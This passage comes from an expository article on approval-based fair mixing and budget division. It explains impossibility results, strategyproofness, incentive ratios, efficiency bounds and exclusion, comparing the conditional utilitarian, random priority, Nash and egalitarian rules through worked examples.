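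A patient reader could check every step by hand. By contrast, Geist and Peters mention two well-known results in combinatorics whose SAT proofs take up 13 gigabytes and 200 terabytes.

The theorem for six agents and four outcomes extends to all larger problems in the same way as the short proof does. For example, if a rule met all three aims for ten agents and seven outcomes, we could let four agents like exactly a, b, c and d, and nobody like the other three outcomes. The rule would then meet all three aims for the remaining six agents and four outcomes, which is impossible.

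### Any two of the three

A rule can meet any two of the three aims. The utilitarian rule is efficient and strategyproof, the conditional utilitarian rule is strategyproof and gives everyone a share, and the *Nash rule*, which maximises the product of the agents' utilities, is efficient and gives everyone a share. The two profiles from the short proof are enough to show which aim each rule fails to meet.

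| Rule | Agent 5's true utility if she is honest | Agent 5's true utility if she reports {b, d} | Aim that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | Positive share: agent 4 gets nothing |
| Conditional utilitarian | 0.9 | 0.8 | Efficiency: c and d both get 0.1 after the lie |
| Nash | 0.87 | 1 | Strategyproofness: agent 5 gains by lying |

When agent 5 is honest, a has four supporters and no other outcome has more than two. The utilitarian rule gives everything to a, which agent 5 likes, but agent 4 gets nothing. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, the four supporters of a give it 0.8, and agent 4 splits her 0.2 between b and c. If agent 5 lies, she moves her 0.2 away from a and puts half of it on d, which she dislikes. She loses 0.1, but the resulting mixture is inefficient for the reported like-sets.

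The Nash rule gives about 0.74 to a and 0.13 each to b and c when agent 5 is honest. If she lies, it gives 0.6 to a and 0.4 to b, an efficient mixture of two outcomes she likes.

### Which lies have to be prevented?

The computer-aided proof already shows that the impossibility holds even if strategyproofness rules out only lies that raise the liar's utility to 1. Brandl and colleagues weaken strategyproofness differently, by considering agents who may hide some of their likes but never claim to like an outcome they dislike. The impossibility still holds for anonymous and neutral rules, and the proof again takes one step. It must use a different lie from agent 5's, because she both hides a like and invents one.

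The opposite restriction, under which agents may add false likes but never hide true ones, does remove the conflict with individual fair share. Agents then cannot gain by lying under the *egalitarian rule*, which maximises the lowest utility, then the next lowest, and so on. This rule is also efficient and gives every agent at least 1/n. Agents can still gain by adding false likes under the Nash rule, and Brandl and colleagues did not know in 2023 whether any other efficient rule could prevent this and also satisfy group fair share.

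The egalitarian rule also has a stronger property, *excludable strategyproofness*, which means that no agent can gain by misreporting if she is barred from the outcomes she reported disliking. In particular, she can't gain by only adding false likes, because an agent who hides none of her likes is not barred from any outcome she likes. In 2024, Moulin listed three open questions about this property: for which numbers of agents and outcomes the Nash rule has it, whether an efficient rule can combine it with unanimous fair share, and whether one can combine it with strict participation.

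Hiding likes, which is a form of free-riding, is thus the harder temptation to remove.

### Limiting the gain from lying

A rule may also be good enough if agents can gain by lying, but never by much. Aziz and colleagues measure this with the *incentive ratio*, the largest factor by which an agent can multiply her utility by lying in any profile. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. The Nash rule has a ratio of 2, so no lie can more than double the liar's utility. The egalitarian rule's ratio grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, so excludable strategyproofness alone does not keep the gains small.

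The bound for the Nash rule has a short proof. Let p be the Nash mixture when agent i is honest and q the mixture when she lies.

1. For any mixture y, divide each agent's utility at y by her utility at p. These n ratios sum to at most n, because otherwise a small move from p towards y would raise the product of utilities.
2. Let r be the Nash mixture for the other n − 1 agents alone. By step 1, their ratios of utility at r to utility at p sum to at most n. The product of these ratios is therefore at most (n/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹, which is less than e, or about 2.72. Agent i's presence thus lowers the product of the others' utilities by a factor of less than e, and the same argument applies whatever she reports.
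3. The product of the others' utilities at q is therefore more than 1/e times the product at r, which is at least as large as the product at p. An average is never below the corresponding geometric mean, so the others' ratios of utility at q to utility at p sum to more than (n − 1)e^(−1/(n − 1)), which is itself more than n − 2.
4. By step 1, all n ratios of utility at q to utility at p sum to at most n. Agent i's own ratio must therefore be less than 2.

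The bound extends to coordinated lies. A group can never misreport in such a way that every member more than doubles her utility.

It is hard to get the ratio below 2 without giving up another property. Aziz and colleagues prove that the ratio is at least 2 for every anonymous, neutral and efficient rule that satisfies group fair share, provided the mixture stays the same when agents stop reporting an outcome that had no share. The proof does not cover efficient rules that guarantee only a positive share. Averaging the Nash mixture with equal shares for all outcomes can lower the ratio to between 1.2 and about 1.33, but only if the Nash mixture has a very small weight. The resulting mixture also gives shares to dominated outcomes.

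A factor of 2 is still a large gain for someone who starts with little. An agent with utility 0.3 might reach almost 0.6, although she would usually need to know a lot about the other agents' reports to find the right lie. The ratio also doesn't measure how often a profitable lie exists.

### When people have more than two levels of preference

When people only like or dislike each outcome, a rule can be efficient, strategyproof and anonymous, but not if it must also give everyone a share. With richer preferences, those first three properties already conflict, and Moulin notes that this holds whether voters report only rankings or also how strong their preferences are.

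For rankings without ties, the conflict follows from Gibbard's theorem, which Lederer (2025) restates in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*. Drawing a ballot at random and adopting its first choice is the only strategyproof and anonymous rule that always selects an outcome everyone ranks first when one exists. An efficient rule must do this, so the random ballot is the only candidate. But it is inefficient when two voters have different first choices and would both prefer a shared second choice for certain to the random draw.

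This argument assumes that efficiency takes the strength of preferences into account. Under a weaker standard, a lottery is inefficient only if another lottery is better for the voters whatever utilities lie behind their rankings. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, point out that the random ballot meets this standard when there are no ties. They prove that when ties are allowed and there are at least four voters and four outcomes, no anonymous and neutral rule that agrees with the random ballot whenever everyone has a single favourite can be both efficient and strategyproof, even in this weaker sense. When voters only like or dislike outcomes, the two standards coincide, because the set of outcomes a voter likes determines how that voter compares any two lotteries.

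The limit on how much an agent can gain by lying also holds for richer preferences. Aziz and colleagues prove that the Nash rule's incentive ratio is still 2 when agents may report any concave utility function. A utility function is concave if the average of two mixtures is always worth at least as much to the agent as the average of their values. Such functions can represent diminishing returns and projects that are useful only in combination.

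## How much efficiency do strategyproof rules with fair shares lose?

Drawing a ballot at random and adopting its first choice is strategyproof and gives everyone a fair share, but the method needs a way to choose when a ballot approves several outcomes. Random priority and the conditional utilitarian rule make this choice differently. By the impossibility theorem, both must sometimes be inefficient, and how much efficiency they lose depends on how they choose.

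### Two ways to complete the random ballot

*Random priority* starts with every outcome and lets the agents narrow the choice one at a time, in random order. The first agent strikes out all the outcomes she dislikes. Each later agent does the same, unless she dislikes everything that remains, in which case the rule skips her. The outcomes left at the end all have the same supporters, so it doesn't matter which one the group adopts. The rule's mixture is the average result over all n! orders. Economists also call this rule random serial dictatorship and use it to assign private goods that cannot be divided.

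The conditional utilitarian rule instead splits each agent's 1/n share equally among the most widely liked of the outcomes she likes. Aziz and colleagues credit the rule to Duddy, who noted that it is strategyproof but did not develop the case for it.

In the five-agent example, the like-sets are {a}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. Under random priority, each agent comes first in a fifth of the orders.

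- If agent 1 comes first, a wins.
- If agent 2 comes first, a and c remain. Agents 1 and 3 would settle on a, agent 4 would settle on c, and agent 5 likes neither. Whichever of agents 1, 3 and 4 comes next decides, so a wins two times out of three.
- If agent 3 comes first, a beats d two times out of three for the same reason.
- If agent 4 comes first, b and c remain. Agent 5 would settle on b and agent 2 on c, so each wins half the time.
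- If agent 5 comes first, b and d each win half the time.

The share of a is therefore (1 + 2/3 + 2/3)/5 = 7/15. The conditional utilitarian rule is easier to calculate. Agents 1, 2 and 3 all put their fifth on a, because it has three supporters and the other outcomes have two each. Agent 4 splits hers between b and c, and agent 5 splits hers between b and d.

| Rule | Shares of a, b, c, d | Utility of agent 1 | Utility of agents 2 and 3 | Utility of agents 4 and 5 | Total utility |
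|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority | 7/15, 1/5, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 2.47 |
| Conditional utilitarian | 3/5, 1/5, 1/10, 1/10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.60 |

Both mixtures are inefficient because they give positive shares to c and d. Moving c's share to a and d's share to b would raise agent 1's utility by 1/6 under random priority and by 1/10 under the conditional utilitarian rule, without making anyone worse off. The conditional utilitarian rule loses less efficiency and gives higher total utility, but agents 4 and 5 do better under random priority.

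The rules also differ in how they treat people who like everything. Suppose an eleventh member joins the chess club and can come on both days. Under random priority, Tuesday still gets 60% of the meetings, because the new member never strikes anything out. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, her 1/11 goes to the more popular day, and Tuesday's share rises to 7/11, or about 64%. Aziz and colleagues point out that leaving such people out would preserve the rule's incentive and fairness properties, and Moulin does leave them out.

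### Why honest reports are safe

Under random priority, an honest report is best for each agent in every order, and therefore best on average. When agent i's turn comes, the earlier agents have left a list of outcomes that does not depend on her report. If she likes something on the list, an honest report gives her utility 1. If she likes nothing on it, no report can help her, since the winner will come from that list.

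Under the conditional utilitarian rule, each agent j's 1/n goes to the winners of an approval vote among only the outcomes j likes. Another agent i has one vote for or against each of these outcomes, as under the utilitarian rule. The same case check that proved the utilitarian rule strategyproof therefore shows that agent i cannot steer more of any other agent's 1/n to outcomes she likes by lying. If she is honest, her own 1/n also goes entirely to outcomes she likes, so she cannot gain by lying.

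In the five-agent example, agent 2 might try to free-ride by claiming to like only c, hiding that she also likes a, which agents 1 and 3 support anyway. Outcome a would then have only two supporters, the same number as d, so agent 3 would split her fifth between them. Agent 2's utility would fall from 0.70 to 0.60. Under random priority, the same lie would lower it from 0.63 to 0.60.

Both rules satisfy unanimous fair share. If s of the n agents like exactly the same outcomes, one of them comes first in s/n of the orders under random priority, and all s then have utility 1. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, these agents together spend s/n on outcomes they all like. The same reasoning proves group fair share for any s agents. One of them comes first with probability s/n under random priority, and they together spend s/n under the conditional utilitarian rule. In both cases, that share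 goes to outcomes that at least one of them likes.

### Group fair share as a division of the budget

If a mixture z satisfies group fair share, we can divide the spending among the agents so that each spends 1/n and only on outcomes she likes. This is the less obvious half of the equivalence that Brandl and colleagues state.

The proof models the agents' spending as flow through pipes. A pipe of capacity 1/n runs from a source to each agent, pipes of unlimited capacity run from each agent to the outcomes she likes, and a pipe of capacity z(a) runs from each outcome a to a drain. We want a total flow of 1, because then every agent spends her full 1/n and every outcome a receives exactly z(a). By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow equals the smallest total capacity of pipes whose removal separates the source from the drain.

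1. Suppose we cut some pipes to stop the flow, and leave the pipes from the source open for s of the agents. Cutting the pipes of the other n − s agents costs (n − s)/n.
2. We cannot afford to cut a pipe of unlimited capacity. We must therefore cut the pipe to the drain from every outcome that at least one of the s agents likes.
3. By group fair share, these outcomes have a total share of at least s/n. The whole cut costs at least (n − s)/n + s/n = 1.

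No cut costs less than 1, so a flow of 1 is possible.

Spending a share of the budget on an outcome adds that share times the outcome's number of supporters to total utility. If each agent must spend her 1/n on outcomes she likes, total utility is therefore highest when she chooses the most widely liked ones. The conditional utilitarian rule does this, so it has the highest total utility of all mixtures that satisfy group fair share. *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (2020) describes the rule in this way. The paper also lists a cruder rule, uncoordinated equal shares, under which each agent splits her 1/n equally among all the outcomes she likes. This rule is also strategyproof, since nobody's report affects anyone else's spending, but it funds dominated outcomes. In the chess club, the three members who can come on Tuesdays and Wednesdays would spend half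 their shares on Wednesdays, which would then get 15% of the year.

Therefore, no mixture that satisfies group fair share can improve on the conditional utilitarian mixture without hurting somebody, because it would need a higher total utility. In the five-agent example, shares of 0.7 for a and 0.3 for b raise agent 1's utility from 0.6 to 0.7 and leave everyone else's unchanged. But this mixture violates group fair share, because agents 4 and 5, who like {b, c} and {b, d}, are two fifths of the electorate, and the total share of the outcomes that at least one of them likes falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

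The improvement breaks group fair share even though neither agent 4 nor agent 5 loses anything. The condition counts the shares of both c and d, although only one of the two agents likes each outcome. Because both agents like b, a smaller share on b gives them the same utility, and the rest can go to a. A group that cares only about its members' utilities, rather than the share its outcomes receive, has no reason to object.

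The efficiency factor measures how far everyone's utility could rise at once. It is 1 for every mixture in this example, so it does not reflect this waste. A lower factor is possible only in populations where everyone can gain at once.

### Which rule wastes less?

The conditional utilitarian rule never gives a lower total utility than random priority, because random priority satisfies group fair share. Aziz and colleagues compare the rules one agent at a time. Random priority selects an outcome agent i likes whenever she comes first in the order, whereas the conditional utilitarian rule puts her 1/n of the probability on the best supported of the outcomes she likes. The totals are equal only if, for each agent, all the undominated outcomes she likes have the same number of supporters. This is true of the chess club, where both rules give 60% Tuesdays and 40% Thursdays. The club is also a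 counterexample to the claim, in a footnote to the preprint of *Fair mixing*, that the rules give the same utilities only if all undominated outcomes have the same number of supporters.

Random priority's total is never higher than the conditional utilitarian rule's, so it can never make some agents better off than that rule does without making others worse off. The conditional utilitarian rule, however, can improve on random priority in this way. Suppose six agents form two trios. Each trio has an outcome that only its three members like, and every pair of agents has an outcome that only those two like.

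Under random priority, the second agent belongs to the same trio as the first with probability 2/5. The trio's outcome then wins, because the third member rules out the pair's outcome when her turn comes. With probability 3/5, the first two agents come from different trios. The only outcome they both like is their own pair's, so the other four agents get nothing. The expected number of satisfied agents is 2/5 × 3 + 3/5 × 2 = 2.4, which gives each agent a utility of 0.4.

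Under the conditional utilitarian rule, each agent puts her sixth of the probability on her trio's outcome. Each trio's outcome then has probability 0.5, so every agent has a utility of 0.5. No outcome satisfies more than three of the six agents, so they cannot all have more than 0.5. Random priority's efficiency factor in this example is therefore 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

The conditional utilitarian rule is also efficient in more profiles than random priority. Random priority gives a positive share to every undominated outcome, because each one wins when all its supporters come first. Whether a mixture is efficient depends only on which outcomes have a positive share, so random priority is efficient only in profiles where every mixture of undominated outcomes is efficient. The conditional utilitarian rule is efficient in all of those profiles, since it never gives a share to a dominated outcome,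 and it is also efficient in some others, such as the example with two trios.

The conditional utilitarian rule is also much easier to compute than random priority. It requires only counting each outcome's supporters and looking through each like-set once, so the time grows polynomially with the numbers of agents and outcomes. Random priority averages over n! orders, which for 20 agents is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. There are better methods than listing them all, but Moulin cites a 2013 proof by Aziz, Brandt and Brill that finding the exact shares is *#P-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem of counting the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. A polynomial-time method would prove that P equals NP.

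A group running a lottery doesn't need to calculate the shares, since it can shuffle the agents once and apply the resulting order. A timetable or a budget does need them. The group could estimate them by shuffling 10,000 times, which usually gets each share right to within about one percentage point, although a very small share could still be wrong by a large proportion. In *Rank Maximal Equal Contribution*, Aziz, Luo and Rizkallah (2018) noted that it was an open question whether a fast method could estimate the shares to within any chosen percentage of their true values.

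Their own proposal extends the conditional utilitarian rule to full rankings with ties. Each agent assigns a 1/n share of the probability to those of her top-ranked outcomes that the most agents rank top, and lower ranks break any ties between these. The extended rule remains easy to compute. It is strategyproof when agents rank outcomes without ties. It is also strategyproof when they only like or dislike each outcome, because it is then the same as the conditional utilitarian rule.

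### The worst case for the conditional utilitarian rule

Aziz and colleagues prove that with n ≥ 5 agents, the efficiency factor of the conditional utilitarian rule is never below

1/n + 3n^(−1/3) × (1 − n^(−1/3)).

With four agents or fewer, the rule is always efficient. The bound is about 0.85 for 10 agents, 0.52 for 100 and 0.27 for 1,000. So with 10 agents, no other mixture could raise everyone's utility by more than about 18%, while with 1,000, everyone's utility could conceivably rise to 3.7 times its level under the rule. For large n, the bound is close to 3 divided by the cube root of n, so it roughly halves when the number of agents grows eightfold.

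The proof is short if we weight the agents, as in the test for efficiency. Let pᵢ be the largest number of supporters of any outcome that agent i likes, and let P be the largest pᵢ. Let n₁ be the number of agents with pᵢ = P.

1. Give each agent i the weight 1/pᵢ. If an outcome has q supporters, each of them has pᵢ ≥ q and therefore a weight of at most 1/q. The outcome's score, which is the total weight of its supporters, is at most 1, and so is the weighted sum of utilities under any mixture.
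2. If another mixture gives everyone t times her present utility, it multiplies the weighted sum by at least t. The new sum is still at most 1, so the efficiency factor 1/t is at least as large as the present weighted sum.
3. Agent i spends her 1/n on outcomes with pᵢ supporters. If pᵢ = P, all of these supporters have weight 1/P, and the outcome's score is exactly 1. Otherwise, agent i contributes 1/pᵢ to the score, and each of the other pᵢ − 1 supporters contributes at least 1/P. The score is then at least 1/pᵢ + (pᵢ − 1)/P, which is never less than 2/√P − 1/P.
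4. All P supporters of a most popular outcome are among the n₁ agents, so P is at most n₁. The expression 2/√P − 1/P falls as P rises, so replacing P with n₁ gives a safe lower bound. The weighted sum is therefore at least n₁/n + (1 − n₁/n) × (2/√n₁ − 1/n₁).
5. This is smallest when n₁ = n^(2/3), where it equals the bound.

Aziz and colleagues construct a family of problems showing that the bound is nearly exact when there are many agents. With 1,000 agents, the construction divides them into a first group of 100 and a second group of 900.

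- All 100 members of the first group like outcome a, and nobody else does.
- Each member of the second group has her own b-outcome. Ten members of the first group also like it, so it has eleven supporters.
- There are 900 c-outcomes, each with ten supporters who all belong to the second group. Each member of the second group likes ten of them.

Under the conditional utilitarian rule, the first group puts its whole share, 0.1, on a. Each member of the second group puts her 0.001 on her own b-outcome, because it has eleven supporters and her c-outcomes have only ten. Each member of the first group likes 90 of the b-outcomes, so her utility is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. Each member of the second group has a utility of 0.001, which is the individual fair share.

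An alternative mixture puts 19/28 of the total on a and divides the remaining 9/28 equally among the c-outcomes. Members of the first group then get 19/28, or about 0.68. Members of the second group each like one c-outcome in 90, so they get 1/280, or about 0.0036. Everyone gets about 3.57 times as much as before, and no mixture can do better for all of them. The efficiency factor is therefore 0.28, compared with a lower bound of 0.271.

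The waste in this example comes from counting supporters without regard to how well off they are. Each member of the second group has her share of the probability put on her b-outcome because it has one more supporter than her c-outcome, even though ten of its eleven supporters already have 190 times her utility. If the second group's shares went to the c-outcomes instead, each member's utility would rise tenfold to 0.01, and the mixture would still satisfy group fair share. Each member of the first group would fall from 0.19 to 0.10. Total utility would drop only from 19.9 to 19.0, but the conditional utilitarian rule always chooses the higher total.

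*Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024) identifies the weakness in the fairness condition that allows this. Letting each agent control 1/n of the budget is a basic form of fairness, but it does not account for what people could gain by pooling their money. The ten supporters of a c-outcome together control 1% of the decision, so each could get a utility of 0.01 if they combined their shares.

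Small versions of the construction lose much less efficiency. Aziz and colleagues give an example with ten agents in two groups of five, where a has five supporters, each of five b-outcomes has four and each of five c-outcomes has three. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, each member of the first group has a utility of 0.8 and each member of the second has 0.1. The best mixture for everyone puts 24/29 on a and 5/29 on the c-outcomes, which raises all utilities by only about a thirtieth. The factor is 29/30, or about 0.97, well above the guaranteed 0.85.

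When n is the cube of a whole number m, the same calculation gives a factor of (3m − 2)/m² for the construction. This is 0.78 for 27 agents and 0.52 for 125. It exceeds the lower bound by (m − 1)/m³, so the two quickly become almost equal as m grows. The construction needs many outcomes (1,801 for 1,000 agents) and a carefully balanced pattern of likes. Losses in small random populations are much smaller.

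### The worst case for random priority

The bad examples for random priority generalise the two trios. In each example, n agents are divided into groups of k, and each group has an outcome that exactly its members like. Every possible set of ℓ agents, where ℓ is smaller than k, also has an outcome that exactly its members like. Sharing the total equally among the groups' outcomes satisfies k agents at a time, and no outcome satisfies more.

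Under random priority, the first ℓ agents in the order always get their way, since there is an outcome that all of them like. If they happen to belong to the same group, the group's outcome wins and satisfies k agents. If not, the outcome for that particular set of ℓ agents wins, and everyone else gets nothing. Let π be the probability that the first ℓ agents belong to the same group:

π = (k − 1)/(n − 1) × (k − 2)/(n − 2) × … × (k − ℓ + 1)/(n − ℓ + 1).

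All agents have the same utility by symmetry, so the efficiency factor is the expected number of satisfied agents divided by k, or

ℓ/k + (1 − ℓ/k) × π.

For two trios and pairs, k is 3, ℓ is 2 and π is 2/5, which gives 0.8 again. In large populations, the best choice of ℓ makes π very small while ℓ is still a small fraction of k. With 1,000 agents in two groups of 500 and ℓ = 9, the first nine agents belong to the same group about 0.4% of the time. Otherwise, the rule satisfies nine agents when it could have satisfied 500.

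| Agents | Conditional utilitarian rule: factor is never below | Random priority: factor in a bad example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The figures for random priority use the best choice of k and ℓ with equal groups. Some of them differ from the table in the preprint of *Fair mixing*. For six agents, the formula gives 80% and the table gives 83%. For 16,384 agents, the formula gives about 0.18% and the table gives 0.12%.

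If k is about n/e and ℓ is about ln(n), the factor is roughly e × ln(n)/n. Random priority's worst case therefore worsens almost in proportion to the number of agents, much faster than the cube root in the bound for the conditional utilitarian rule. Moulin still listed the exact worst case as an open question in 2024. The factor is at least 1/n, because every agent gets at least 1/n under random priority and nobody can get more than 1. The exact worst case is therefore lower than in these examples by at most a factor of about e × ln(n).

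No real group would face the most extreme examples, since an outcome for every set of nine out of 1,000 agents means more than 10²¹ outcomes. But random priority does badly even when the sets are only pairs. With 1,000 agents in groups of 50, this takes about half a million outcomes, and random priority achieves a factor of about 0.09, a third of what the conditional utilitarian rule guarantees for any number of outcomes.

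### Smaller guarantees cost less

These bounds apply to two particular rules. The impossibility theorem covers all rules of this kind, but it does not give the size of the loss. The loss can be tiny if the guaranteed share is allowed to be tiny.

Suppose a group gives 99% of the total to the outcomes that the utilitarian rule selects and divides the remaining 1% by the conditional utilitarian rule. An average of two strategyproof rules with fixed weights is strategyproof, because honest reporting is best under both rules. Every agent gets at least 0.01/n, so positive share holds. Total utility is at least 99% of the maximum, so no other division can raise every agent's utility by more than about 1%. The efficiency factor is therefore at least 0.99 for any number of agents and outcomes.

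The four Thursday members of the chess club would get 0.4% of the meetings under this rule, or about one meeting in five years. Raising the weight on the conditional utilitarian part from 1% to 10% would give them 4%, or about two meetings a year, and would still keep the factor at 0.9 or more. But the individual fair share in a club of ten is 10%, which would require a weight of at least 25%. In other profiles, such as the one with 1,000 agents, the conditional utilitarian rule gives some agents exactly 1/n and the utilitarian rule gives them nothing, so any positive weight on the utilitarian part violates individual fair share.

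## Does excluding people from outcomes they claim to dislike restore honesty?

A group can also deter lies by excluding people from outcomes they say they dislike. A chess player who says she cannot come on Thursdays then has to stay away on Thursdays. If the group can enforce this, the egalitarian rule achieves full efficiency, honest reports and a share of at least 1/n for everyone, but it ignores how many people want the same thing.

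### The egalitarian rule

Since the egalitarian rule maximises the lowest utility, then the next lowest, and so on, we can find its mixture with a series of linear programmes.

1. Find the largest t such that some mixture gives every agent a utility of at least t.
2. For each agent, check whether she could get more than t while everyone else keeps at least t. If not, she is stuck, and we fix her utility at t. At least one agent is stuck, because otherwise we could average the mixtures that lift each agent above t, and everyone would have more than t.
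3. Repeat both steps for the remaining agents, holding the fixed utilities constant, until nobody remains.

In the five-agent example, with like-sets {a}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}, one round is enough. Agent 1 needs a share of at least t for a, and agent 4 needs at least t for b and c together, so t is at most 1/2. If t is 1/2, nothing remains for d, so agent 5 needs b to get the other half. The rule therefore gives a and b 1/2 each, and every agent gets utility 1/2.

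Now suppose that agent 5 likes {a, b} instead, as in the short proof of the impossibility. Agents 1 and 4 still limit t to 1/2, so a gets half, and b and c share the other half. Agents 1, 3 and 4 each get exactly 1/2. Agent 2 gets 1/2 plus the share of c, and agent 5 gets 1/2 plus the share of b. The second round gives b and c 1/4 each, which raises agents 2 and 5 to 3/4.

The egalitarian rule is efficient because any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would also improve the list of utilities when compared from the lowest up. It also satisfies individual fair share. If we pick one liked outcome for each of the n agents and give each pick 1/n of the probability, everyone gets a utility of at least 1/n, and the egalitarian rule makes the lowest utility at least that high.

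### How hiding a like pays

Since the rule is efficient and gives everyone a share, the impossibility theorem implies that agents can sometimes gain by lying. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues give an example with three agents whose like-sets are {a, b}, {b} and {c}. With honest reports, b dominates a, and b and c each get probability 1/2. If agent 1 claims to like only a, no two agents appear to like the same outcome, and each outcome gets probability 1/3. Agent 1 can still enjoy b, which the rule provides for agent 2, so her true utility rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But if the group excludes her from b, she gets only 1/3.

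Exclusion also removes the gain from the lie in the short proof of the impossibility. Agent 5, who likes {a, b}, gets a utility of 3/4 if she is honest. If she claims to like {b, d}, a and b get probability 1/2 each. Her utility is then 1 if she can use both outcomes, but only 1/2 if the group excludes her from a.

Without exclusion, agents can often gain by lying. In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz and colleagues drew 1,000 random profiles of 100 agents and ten outcomes from each of three models. In 97% to 100% of the profiles, some agent could gain by lying under the egalitarian rule. The best lie multiplied the liar's utility by about 1.74 on average, compared with 1.11 to 1.18 under the Nash rule. In almost all profiles, some agent could gain a lot under the egalitarian rule by voting only for liked outcomes that would otherwise get no share. Agent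 1 does this when she claims to like only a.

### What exclusion has to prevent

Let L be an agent's true like-set and R her report. Let z be the mixture when she is honest and y the mixture when she reports R, and write z(L) for the total share that z gives to the outcomes in L. Strategyproofness requires z(L) ≥ y(L) for every possible report. *Excludable strategyproofness* requires only

z(L) ≥ y(L ∩ R),

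where L ∩ R contains the outcomes that she both likes and admits to liking.

Exclusion makes no difference if she only adds false likes, because L ∩ R is then the same as L. If she only hides true likes, L ∩ R is the same as R, so she loses access to every outcome she hides.

A rule that prevents both kinds of lie also prevents combinations of them. Let K = L ∩ R, and let x be the mixture when she reports K. She cannot gain by hiding likes, so z(L) ≥ x(K). An agent whose true like-set was K could not gain by adding false likes, so x(K) ≥ y(K). Hence z(L) ≥ y(K), as required. If K is empty, lying gives her access to nothing she likes.

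### Why the egalitarian rule passes

Aziz and colleagues prove that the egalitarian rule is excludable strategyproof by comparing its rounds under two reports. Suppose agent i can report either a set S or a larger set T that contains S. Let y be the egalitarian mixture when she reports S and z the mixture when she reports T, with the other agents' reports fixed.

1. Consider any round before the one that fixes agent i's utility under report S. Reporting T instead makes no difference to this round. It cannot lower t, because y is still available and gives nobody less. Suppose it raised t. We could then blend a little of z into y, which would lift all the other remaining agents above t. Agent i is already above t under report S, so a small enough blend would leave her above it. But then t could have been higher under report S too. The same kind of blend shows that the same agents are stuck.
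2. Now let t be the value in the round that fixes agent i's utility under report S, so y(S) = t. Since y is still available under report T, every remaining agent gets at least t there too. Therefore z(T) ≥ y(S), and an agent who truly likes T cannot gain by hiding some of it.
3. The mixture z also gives every other remaining agent at least t. If z(S) were above t, agent i would not have been stuck at t under report S. Therefore z(S) ≤ y(S), and an agent who truly likes S cannot gain by claiming to like T.

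*Truthful Cake Sharing* (Bei, Lu and Suksompong, 2021) extends the result to groups that choose parts of a shared resource up to a fixed total, such as hours in a sports hall. Members can want any stretches of time, which gives them more ways to lie, but they still can't gain by lying under the egalitarian rule if the hall turns them away at times they claimed not to want. If ten members can choose up to half the available time, the rule guarantees each of them at least 1/11 of the time she wants. No other truthful rule can guarantee more if it considers only how much time each set of members wants, and not when.

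The result depends on measuring utility in hours. Suppose two members want different thirds of the day and can have only a third of the day between them. The egalitarian rule gives each a sixth of the day. If the rule instead gave each member the same fraction of the time she asked for, one of them could claim to want the third that neither wants as well, and might then get 2/9 of the day at times she really wants.

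### Where exclusion is possible

Exclusion does not harm honest agents in this model, because they get no benefit from outcomes they dislike. However, the organiser must know who reported what, which rules out a secret ballot, and must be able to keep people out. Aziz and colleagues point out that a club can easily turn away members who said they could not attend, and that a broadcaster can block channels on cable but not over the air. Bei and colleagues add that a computer system can deny users access to files they did not request, but that keeping people out of cleaned streets or public parks may be hard or costly.

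Enforcement need not be perfect. Suppose agent 1 in the three-agent example lies but still gets into a fraction q of the b meetings. Her utility is then 1/3 + q/3, which exceeds the 1/2 she gets from honesty only if q is above 1/2. The club therefore has to turn her away from at least half of those meetings to remove her incentive to lie.

Bei and colleagues prove that when resources are open to everyone, no truthful and efficient rule of the kind they study can guarantee every member a positive fraction of what she wants, even in a group of two. This conflict does not arise for two members in fair mixing. A single outcome there can receive the whole total, whereas a group sharing a sports hall can book each hour only once.

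### The Nash rule fails even with exclusion

Exclusion doesn't make honesty safe under every efficient rule. Bei and colleagues give an example for the Nash rule, which maximises the product of utilities, and the example also works for mixtures. Agents 1, 2 and 3 like a, and agents 4, 5 and 6 like b. There are six further outcomes, one for each pair of agents with one member from {2, 3} and the other from {4, 5, 6}. Agent 1 and both members of the pair like that outcome.

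Every outcome has three supporters, so the six utilities always sum to 3. With honest reports, both the Nash rule and the egalitarian rule choose a and b with probability 1/2 each, which gives everyone a utility of 1/2. Now suppose agent 1 hides that she likes a.

| Rule | Agent 1's utility if honest | After the lie, if she can use a | After the lie, if the group keeps her out of a |
|---|---|---|---|
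| Egalitarian | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Nash | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

After the lie, the Nash rule gives b a quarter and each of the six further outcomes an eighth. Outcome a no longer gets a share, so excluding agent 1 from it does not hurt her. The egalitarian rule still gives outcome a a share of 3/13, and she loses enough by being excluded from it that she does not gain from lying. The example extends to larger problems in the same way as the impossibility proofs, so the Nash rule fails excludable strategyproofness whenever there are at least six agents and eight outcomes.

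The known gains from adding false likes under the Nash rule are much smaller. Aziz and colleagues report a profile of 36 agents in which an agent who likes only outcome a raises that outcome's share from 0.4164 to 0.4180 by claiming to like b as well.

### Forty people count as one

Under the egalitarian rule, adding a second agent with the same like-set as the first changes nothing. Both have the same utility under every mixture, so each linear programme repeats a constraint. If 40 agents like only a and one likes only b, the egalitarian rule gives a and b half each, whereas unanimous fair share would give a at least 40/41, or about 98%. Under the egalitarian rule, the chess club would meet equally often on Tuesdays and Thursdays, although six members need Tuesdays and four need Thursdays.

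Strict participation fails for the same reason. If 39 of the 40 agents have voted, the last one can abstain without affecting the result.

Aziz and colleagues think the rule suits a club that must offer important training to all its members, because each kind of schedule then needs enough sessions however many people share it. They consider it unsuitable for public budgets and broadcasting, where the number of people who share a preference should matter.

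### Can exclusion protect groups too?

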